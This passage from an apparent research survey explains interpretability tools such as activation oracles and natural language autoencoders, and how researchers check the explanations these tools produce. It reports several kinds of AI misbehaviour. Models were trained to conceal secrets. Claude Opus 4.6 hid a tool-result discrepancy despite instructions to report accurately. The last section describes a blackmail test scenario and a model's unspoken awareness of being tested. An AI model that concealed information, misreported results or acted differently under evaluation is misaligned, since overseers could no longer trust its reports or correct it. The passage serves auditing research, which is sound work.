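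Researchers can also use graphs to compare two models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used them to study why a reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders, when the base model it came from behaves differently. Part of the influence on "Wait" came from earlier words that also signalled a change of course. This fits the base model's existing tendency to continue patterns it has seen.

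### What the graphs leave out

The error terms have no labels, so any influence that passes through them is unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses two scores to measure how much of the influence in a graph bypasses them.

The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that the graph explains, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. If a latent receives 1.5 from another latent, 0.3 from an input token and 0.2 from an error term, the graph explains 1.8 of its 2.0 total input, or 90%.

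The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input to the output without passing through an error term. This is a stricter standard because errors accumulate along a path. If five steps in a row are each 90% explained, only about 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence reaches the output through labelled nodes.

*Cross-Layer TopK* tested whether letting some layers use more latents than others would reduce these errors. On 100 prompts, this produced modest gains of 0.04 in the replacement score and 0.008 in the completeness score over giving every layer the same number.

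Neither score covers attention. Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it can show that information moved from "grab it" to a later position but not why the model attended to those words. The scores also don't measure whether the labels are right, and any mistakes in the labels carry over to the graph. Absorption is a particular problem because, for the word "short", the path for "starts with S" would run through a different latent.

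Reading the graphs also takes a lot of work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the most influential latents but still keeps up to 7,500 per graph before pruning. People then usually group related latents and name each group by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of this grouping. Each graph still describes only one prompt, so finding out whether the model plans its rhymes in general means repeating the analysis on many others.

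## Translating activations into sentences

Lenses and sparse autoencoders return lists of words or labels, and a person still has to work out how the items fit together. Language models summarise text well, so researchers have tried using them to summarise activations. One model, the target, processes some text. A second model, the reader, receives an activation from the target in place of a word in its input and writes about it in sentences. The reader is usually a copy of the target, and the methods differ mainly in how much training the reader gets.

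### Inserting an activation into a prompt

In the simplest methods, the reader gets no extra training. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used these steps:

1. Run the model on the text of interest and record the activation at one layer and position.
2. Start a new run of the same model on a prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a placeholder.
3. At an early layer, replace the activation at the placeholder with the recorded one.
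4. Let the model write its answer as usual.

Chen and colleagues used the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and inserted the same activation into five placeholders at layer 3. The activation can come from a much later layer, so the method assumes that directions keep roughly the same meaning throughout the network. They think this is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream. The logit lens depends on a similar assumption, which often fails in early layers.

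A language model tends to keep writing once it has started, so the answer may contain more than the activation does. If the answer is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might hold all of that or only the mountain's name. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score:

score = P(word, with the activation) − P(word, without it),

where both probabilities take the prompt and the words written so far as given. Suppose the activation raises the probability of "Mount" from 0.01 to 0.60. The score is 0.59, so the word very likely comes from the activation. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.88 without it, the score is only 0.02. Low scores are harder to interpret. "Everest" follows "Mount" so often that it could also score low, even if the activation clearly stands for that mountain.

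Chen and colleagues tested the method by having the model read scenes from text-based games and interpreting its activation at the last mention of an object. The prompt offered two possible states for the object, such as open and closed. The answers were right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which is similar to the accuracy of a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples. This is good for a method without training, but choosing between two answers is much easier than giving a correct free description.

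Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) independently developed a more general form of the same idea in *Patchscopes*. A researcher chooses a text, position, model and layer to take an activation from, then chooses each of these again for where to insert it. Many earlier methods are special cases. For example, inserting the activation at the last layer gives the logit lens. The two models can also differ, so researchers can use a more capable model to interpret the activations of a weaker one.

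Models that haven't been trained to read activations do so unreliably. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) reports that they did little better than chance on yes/no questions about activations from seven datasets. The prompt format may partly explain this, but ordinary training also gives a model no reason to learn how to interpret an activation from layer 40 that appears in place of a word.

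### Training a reader on questions with known answers

The obvious remedy is to train the reader, but nobody has correct descriptions of ordinary activations to train it on. *LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), gets around this by giving the target a known instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recording its activations during a conversation. Another language model, which is shown the instruction, writes questions and answers about how the target will behave. The reader then learns to give those answers from the activations. With a different instruction, for example, the right answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" might be "Formal and professional".

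Pan and colleagues report that their reader uncovered hidden instructions better than competing probes did. They could also use it to steer the target towards behaviour that was not in the reader's training data.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that could answer almost any question, which they call an activation oracle. Its prompt gives the number of the layer, a row of placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, they add one recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

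h becomes h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales v to the length of h, then adds the two. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20, so v shrinks to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, whose typical lengths vary a lot, and even the difference between two activations.

They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

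- questions about the target's instructions, taken from *LatentQA*
- seven classification datasets rewritten as yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true
- context prediction, in which the oracle reproduces up to 20 words or word pieces that came just before or after the recorded activations.

Context prediction made up about 60% of the mixture and needs no labelling, because the answers come from the text. Training for a target with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and training for a target with 70 billion took 90 hours on a somewhat newer processor.

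### Results on models with secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that differed from those used in training. Other researchers had trained each of these models further to hide something. One set of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle was trained on activations from only the original model, and the word appeared nowhere in the text. When asked for the word, the oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

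The gain was smaller (59% against 52%) for models that secretly followed an encoded instruction in the prompt. For these models, the right prompts worked better still, without any examination of the models' internals. On a third kind of secret, the user's gender, the oracle outperformed every other method.

In a fourth test, the models had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, on the same harmless prompt. An auditing agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the training had changed. It scored about 2 out of 5, which means it named the right field. An existing method that needed tuning for each model did equally well.

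A harder test used models trained on invented biographies of 100 people. The prompt contained only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to identify facts such as the person's favourite food. On three open models, its accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The open models answered over 80% of direct questions correctly, so the oracle missed most of the facts they had learned. Part of the reason may be that a name alone does not make the model represent the facts in its activations. Linear probes reached only 25% accuracy on a similar earlier dataset.

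Making the training more varied by replacing some of the labelled questions with context prediction improved most scores, even with the total held at 400,000 examples. Using all one million examples improved them further. However, every secret in these tests came from a narrow round of extra training, which changes a model in fewer ways than training a commercial product does.

### Why labelled answers limit the reader

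Training an oracle to answer a question requires knowing the correct answer. Researchers know that the target will talk like a pirate because they told it to, but they don't know whether it has concluded by itself that a user is lying, so they can't write a correct training answer for that activation. The oracle may still answer such a question well, but only by generalising from simpler ones. Context prediction doesn't solve this, because it teaches the oracle to recover the text, not what the target inferred from it.

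A trained reader can also make its own inferences. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives the example of a target that encodes several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might combine those facts and output "Irish". A linear probe is less likely to do this, because it can only take a weighted sum of the activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace some false and vague answers to the *LatentQA* data in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Many of the dataset's questions are about details of the prompt that the activations may not hold, so the oracle learns to guess. They built a replacement dataset from the target model's written reasoning. A language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first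 part, but the activations there might already contain the answer.

This change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a benchmark designed by Bauer and colleagues, where 0 is chance. Adding activations from five neighbouring layers, text written by the target, and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gain in capability marginal, and think the main benefit is that answers are more specific and less often invented.

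They also found two simple ways to get more out of an existing oracle. Some oracles answer "No" to nearly every yes/no question, so a researcher can instead rank the cases by how strongly the oracle favours "Yes". On one task, the oracle's answers had an accuracy of 0.50, while the ranking had an AUROC of 0.83. For open questions, a researcher can ask ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. On the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the oracle would give about 183 correct answers instead of 466, and only 11 wrong ones.

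### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer comes without any indication of which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, place a short list of concepts between the activation and the reader so that a person can check. An encoder scores each activation a against 32,768 learned directions and keeps only the 16 highest scores, as a TopK sparse autoencoder does:

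a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b).

The reader, here called the decoder, receives only a′ and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many different questions.

Huang and colleagues train mostly on ordinary web text, which they cut into passages of three consecutive 16-token pieces. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the first two pieces. The decoder must then predict the third from the concepts the encoder finds in the second, without seeing the text of the first two. The researchers train the encoder and decoder together, then train the decoder further on labelled questions about what the target assumes about its user.

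On gender and age, two user attributes held out from this training, the decoder eventually matched a *LatentQA* reader that received the full activation. A version with a ready-made sparse autoencoder as its encoder did much worse. The concepts became easier to interpret with more text, but only up to about 100 million tokens.

The list of concepts can support the decoder's answer or raise doubts about it. When the target refuses a harmful request, its refusal usually mentions the user's safety, while the decoder's answer tends to mention legal liability. Concepts labelled with liability are active in these cases, so researchers have specific concepts to ablate. In another example, the decoder was asked whether the target assumed the user was male. The relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name was in the conversation. Such labels can be too narrow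 or too broad, like those of sparse autoencoders.

### Natural language autoencoders

The verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented in May 2026 learns without correct descriptions, because another model tests each description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the method uses three copies of one language model:

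- The target stays unchanged and supplies an activation h.
- The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z.
- The reconstructor receives only z and produces ĥ, an estimate of h. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned linear map at the end.

Training reduces the average reconstruction error,

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

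over many activations and the explanations written for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so that unusually long ones don't dominate.

The loss is hard to interpret by itself, because activations from the same layer have a good deal in common. The researchers therefore compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄, which is the variance of the activations. The fraction of variance explained is

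FVE = 1 − loss / variance.

If the variance is 0.8 and the loss is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The same example shows how cosine similarity, another common measure, can overstate the quality of a reconstruction. If ĥ also has length 1, a squared error of 0.24 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.88. But with a variance of 0.8, always guessing the average direction gives a cosine similarity of about 0.45.

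### The warm start

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense, which the reconstructor can't learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

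Claude Opus 4.5 never receives the activation, so its lists are informed guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They try to limit these by using mostly web-like text instead of conversations, where Claude might add its own ideas about what an assistant should be thinking. The style of the lists, short paragraphs with a topic heading, persists through the rest of training.

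### The reinforcement learning step

The second stage needs no descriptions from outside. Each step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write several explanations of each.
2. Have the reconstructor turn every explanation back into an activation, and measure the error.
3. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with a smaller error become more likely.
4. Adjust the reconstructor so that it makes a smaller error on the same explanations.

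The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of discrete words, and backpropagation can't carry the error back through them. Each explanation's reward is its negative squared reconstruction error, −‖h − ĥ‖², which training compares with the rewards of other explanations for the same activation. If four explanations have errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, the average is 0.26. The first is 0.06 better than average, so it becomes more likely, and the last is 0.06 worse, so it becomes less likely.

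Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the logarithm of the error to compute the reward because a few errors in Gemma were very large. Scaling the activations now prevents these large errors. Informal tests suggest that removing the logarithm slows training but makes the writing noticeably better.

The reward depends only on reconstruction, so strings of odd symbols would do as well as English if the reconstructor learned to decode them. Some early runs without the warm start did drift into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. A penalty discourages this. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), it measures how far the verbalizer's choice of next words has moved since the warm start:

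KL = sum over words of p × log(p/q),

where p is a word's current probability and q its probability just after the warm start. Training then maximises the reward minus a small multiple of KL. A word that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.11 to the sum. A strange symbol that goes from 0.001 to 0.5 adds 3.1, so the verbalizer uses it only if the reconstruction improves a great deal. The penalty keeps the text close to ordinary English, but it doesn't make the claims in it true.

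### Results and cost

After this stage, the natural language autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. The explanations also became more informative on tests with known answers, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

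For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. This stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, while the smallest oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained took 10 processor-hours. That oracle's target model was less than a third of the size, but most of the difference arises because the reinforcement learning stage has to train two language models and sample many explanations.

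Using the verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts of about this length the practical limit. Researchers who only want to try the method can skip training. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public website that runs ready-made versions for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a default limit of 1,920 tokens an hour.

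Lin and Chanin also fed the verbalizer directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of activations. It sometimes produced reasonable labels, though they stress that the trial was informal and that they don't know why it works. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a model trained to label a latent from its direction rather than from example passages.

### The cycle-consistent version

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design, called cycle-consistent activation oracles, which also has a verbalizer, a reconstructor, a supervised warm start and a penalty on unusual text. One of Chalnev's tests shows that a description can do well in reconstruction without explaining much. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a description was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, linear probes classified those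 same activations better than the descriptions did.

These results are compatible because recognising an activation takes much less information than describing it fully. "A recipe that has just listed the eggs" might fit only one of 1,000 unrelated passages, even if it leaves out everything the model has worked out about the next step. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also cites a study by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use explanations written for another model. Quality fell by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the explanations' content is therefore probably about the text, which both models would represent, rather than how one model processes it.

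### Reading more layers and longer texts

The original verbalizer receives one activation from one layer, and can miss whatever the target represents elsewhere. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a verbalizer for Qwen3 8B the activations from 28 layers at once, along with a weighted average of those at earlier positions. The reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer, because rebuilding more brought no clear benefit. The extra layers helped with several of the secret-word models, in which the word was easier to read from early layers. The earlier positions helped mainly with guessing when a passage of prose was written.

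To reduce false claims, they added 50 final training steps in which a language model compared each explanation with the text and rewarded accurate claims. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward from the beginning, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

For long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing average the activations over windows of tokens and explain each average. With windows of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 625 explanations instead of 10,000. How much information this loses depends on what one is looking for. The secret word showed up mostly at a single token, so every increase in window length made it harder to find. Signs that the model was making up a fact were spread over the whole invented passage, and averaging made them clearer until the window became longer than the passage.

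They also found that a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful explanation. Scores on all their tests improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and about when a text was written, even though the reconstruction kept improving. Anyone training a verbalizer therefore needs tests other than the FVE to decide when to stop.

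In one test, Qwen3 8B was better at guessing an author's age or native language from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations probably encoded this information, even though the model couldn't state it when asked. The test wouldn't work as well on stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 could tell much more from the text alone.

Other follow-up research deals with models modified after the verbalizer was trained. Auditors often receive such models, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new verbalizer for each one would cost more than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an existing verbalizer can be reused on lightly modified copies with little loss of FVE. It also tests whether a verbalizer can describe the difference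 between two models' activations, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracle.

### Asking a question or reading a description

Asking a specific question works better than requesting an unprompted description when the researcher knows what to look for. The answers are short and easy to compare across many activations, whereas a description covers only a few topics and may leave out the one that matters. If the question will stay the same and labelled examples exist, a linear probe takes less compute than either and is often more accurate. An oracle is better suited to one-off questions, or to those that need more than a yes or no, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. On that question, Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle did better with more context, averaging 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50.

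Descriptions are useful at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions and found references to Russian long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle about the user's native language.

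They also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an answer to a question, because the question gives the reader something to guess from. Suppose the prior odds that the model represents the user as Russian are 1 to 20. If an oracle asked about this outputs "yes" in 80% of the cases where it is true and 40% of those where it isn't, a "yes" doubles the odds to 1 to 10. If a verbalizer's descriptions mention Russian in only 40% of the true cases but in 1% of the others, a mention multiplies the odds by 40, to 2 to 1. The weakness of descriptions is that they can omit what the model represents, as they do here in 60% of the true cases.

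Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasings of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes scoring a set of candidate phrases against the activation instead of generating text freely. This method can only find phrases that are among the candidates.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned partly trained verbalizers into oracles by training them on some *LatentQA* questions. These oracles did better than one with no earlier training on activations, but training on predicting the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute. Bauer and colleagues still expect autoencoders to become the better starting point. They suggest generating many descriptions of the same activation and writing training questions only about topics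 on which most of the descriptions agree.

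## Checking whether the written explanation is true

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can write a true sentence about an activation without getting the content from the activation. It may use a hint in the question or draw an inference that the target model never drew. If the activation preserves enough of the input, the verbalizer can also recover the input text and describe that instead of the target's interpretation of it.

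### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests whether verbalization methods extract anything from activations that can't be learned from the input text. The paper defines privileged information as information that someone can get by examining the model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

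The evaluation began with questions from earlier papers, such as which currency is used in a country mentioned in the input. A *LatentQA* reader given the activations of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 64% correctly on average across six sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B also averaged 64% when given only the input text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the average was 61% with the reader and 68% with the text alone. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a reader describes the target model's processing.

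Activations also preserve enough of the input that a reader could recover the text and answer from it. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input from a full layer of activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. That copy's average over the six sets was again 64%, though it did better than the reader on some and worse on others.

To separate the reader's knowledge from the target's, they trained target models on biographies of people who don't exist and questioned readers that had not had this training. In one version, each person's details suited the name. In another, the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and in a third they made up both the names and the details. For the person's country of origin, the accuracy was:

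| Facts the target had learned | Text only | Untrained reader (*Patchscopes*) | Trained reader (*LatentQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained reader evidently reached 72% by relying on its own associations between names and countries, not by reading the target's new knowledge. Its success disappeared once the name was no longer a clue to the answer. When readers were given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled details, their answers matched the original details more often than the shuffled ones.

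Li and colleagues then reversed the mismatch, using a reader that had learned the made-up facts and a target that had not. A reader that only described activations should score zero, but the trained reader scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses could explain the lower scores. Even those guesses must have come from the reader, because the target had never learned the facts.

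These experiments used fairly small models. The activation oracles, whose training was more varied, later recovered a minority of similar facts, so a reader can recover some knowledge that only the target has. Li and colleagues suggest testing readers on more cases where the reader and the target would give different answers.

### Oracles on harder questions

In early 2026, another group tested activation oracles on Qwen 3 32B, using several tasks where the nearby text would not reveal the answer. They concluded that the oracles were hard to use. In one test, the model worked on pairs of problems, one complete and one missing necessary information. The researchers collected 54 short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning about both problems in a pair. For 53 of the phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both problems on whether information was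 missing.

Another test examined moments when the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The researchers changed an earlier step so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but in the same words. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those words. In a larger set of about 2,300 cases, roughly 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers removed answers that a language model could have given from the preceding text.

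The oracle did better when the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the change at a strength where the output had barely changed and a language model reading that output did not detect it. So the oracle can get some information from activations that is missing from the text, but not reliably.

Bauer and colleagues, whose team includes one of the critics, attribute the near-chance results on yes/no questions largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". Their AUROC of 0.83 came from a test of whether a model's answer shifts toward the user's opinion. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the critics also got an AUROC of 0.60 on their own version of the test, using 20 examples. The retrained oracle is less vague, with a score for concrete answers of 0.205 instead of 0.076, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues say that it still hallucinates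 frequently, and that in many settings a researcher could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Checking claims against the input

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question to produce a description, but their descriptions still contain false claims. The simplest check is to compare the claims with the text the target model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims from each description and judge them. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

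In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examine explanations from the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these explanations either contradicted the input text or had no support in it, and those claims made up 55% to 75% of the wording. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An explanation of the activation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then gave two more names, and all three were wrong.

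That description correctly conveys that the text is about to reveal someone's real name, which is why descriptions full of errors can still be useful. When Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the description of a text, it correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text and picked the real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

They then trained autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the confabulation rate stayed flat on Claude models. The results may not conflict, since the two teams used different models and judges, but neither team found that better reconstruction reduces false claims.

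Rewarding a verbalizer directly for accuracy throughout training can make its explanations vague. Bazzani and Mossing give the example of a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but would fit many other notices.

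Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than details. For example, if a text is about Korean historical records, a claim about its subject is more likely to be right than a claim that it cites a particular chronicle. Most of the false details were still related to the subject.

Another check is whether the verbalizer repeats a claim. When it was run on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. But neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so the verbalizer can also make the same mistake several times in a row.

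All these results concern claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. A claim that the model is planning or suspects something can't be checked this way. The error rates for claims about the input are a reason to doubt these other claims too, and the remaining checks try to test them in other ways.

### Deleting and rewording claims

If a claim describes something in the activation, deleting that claim from the explanation should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but individual results were too noisy to show whether a given claim was true. Deleting a false claim related to the subject also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim.

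A false claim can help the reconstructor, which only has to find the right activation. For example, the name of a Korean king who doesn't appear in the text still points towards Korean court history. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects to the method in general on these grounds. It argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can contain enough too.

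*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests how well one released autoencoder's reconstructor can separate correct descriptions from incorrect ones. The reconstructor turns competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation is closer to the real one wins. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a fluent copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the second result is hardly distinguishable from chance. A person judging the descriptions would do even worse, because they would have no real activation to compare with.

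The opposite error is possible as well, because deleting a true and informative claim may cost nothing. Lek and colleagues show this with a small example. Activations and reconstructions both have length 1, so the squared error is

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2(h · ĥ).

If a description fits several equally likely activations whose average is μ, the lowest average error the reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose the possible activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so without a description the error is 2. A true statement that the activation is horizontal rules out two activations, but the remaining two also average (0, 0), so the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues propose training the reconstructor to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, a task where such a statement does help. This method kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the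 growth in confabulation.

Rewording a description tests whether it contains a private code. A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop one, in which word order or odd phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. A paraphrase would destroy such a code and make the reconstruction much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially, but these changes also remove information.

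*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the same result for the one autoencoder it studies. After another model reworded a description, the reconstruction moved by only 2.1% of the distance to a different activation's description. The words therefore seem to carry their ordinary meaning, which is necessary for checking a description, but the description could still be false.

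A verbalizer could also achieve a good reconstruction by copying out the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation, though descriptions of under 500 tokens are too short to hold the longest inputs. The risk grows when the verbalizer receives more activations. Bazzani and Mossing tried a version that reads 12 positions at once, and the longest run it copied averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 using the 12-position verbalizer's descriptions, so quotation alone could account for a large part of the score.

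### Comparing with features and steering

Another way to check an explanation is to compare it with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between explanations and active features, but the comparison is loose because features are usually broader than the claims. For example, an active feature for Korean history would support a claim about a Korean king even if the claim named the wrong one.

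Steering tests whether the content of a description affects the model's output. The researchers edit the description and have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, ĥ_original and ĥ_edited. The difference gives a direction,

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original,

which they add to the target's activation:

h becomes h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

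The researchers tried this on the rhyme about the carrot, where Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered only at that position. With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

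The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The description of the rhyme therefore captured information the model uses, but the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 may read from the wrong layer or reconstruct only part of that information.

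A simpler explanation is that a vector made from text full of mice just makes the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number. Its output never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model at the end of the formula. It gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector.

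The edit contained no new numbers for the model to repeat, so the result is better evidence that the description captured how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour is fragile. The share of even answers changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

The remaining cases come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

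The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

An attribution graph supported the first part. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it had more influence on the final answer than a feature for the tool's 492. The graph doesn't test the second part. That conclusion rests on earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and descriptions can easily leave things out.

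The other case is the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered some English prompts in other languages. After reading the descriptions of the Russian example, the researchers counted how often the descriptions named each language in five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Mentions of the language the model switched to appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. A verbalizer that merely tended to mention foreign languages would not produce this pattern.

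The model did not need the word "vodka" in the Russian prompt as a cue. "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found the examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. The evidence is stronger here than in the other cases because the descriptions led to a prediction about the training data, which is outside the model and can be checked by anyone with access to it. Establishing that these examples caused the behaviour would still require training the model without them.

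### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in simulated situations where the model could do harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would otherwise. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test. In one transcript where it didn't, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description that read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

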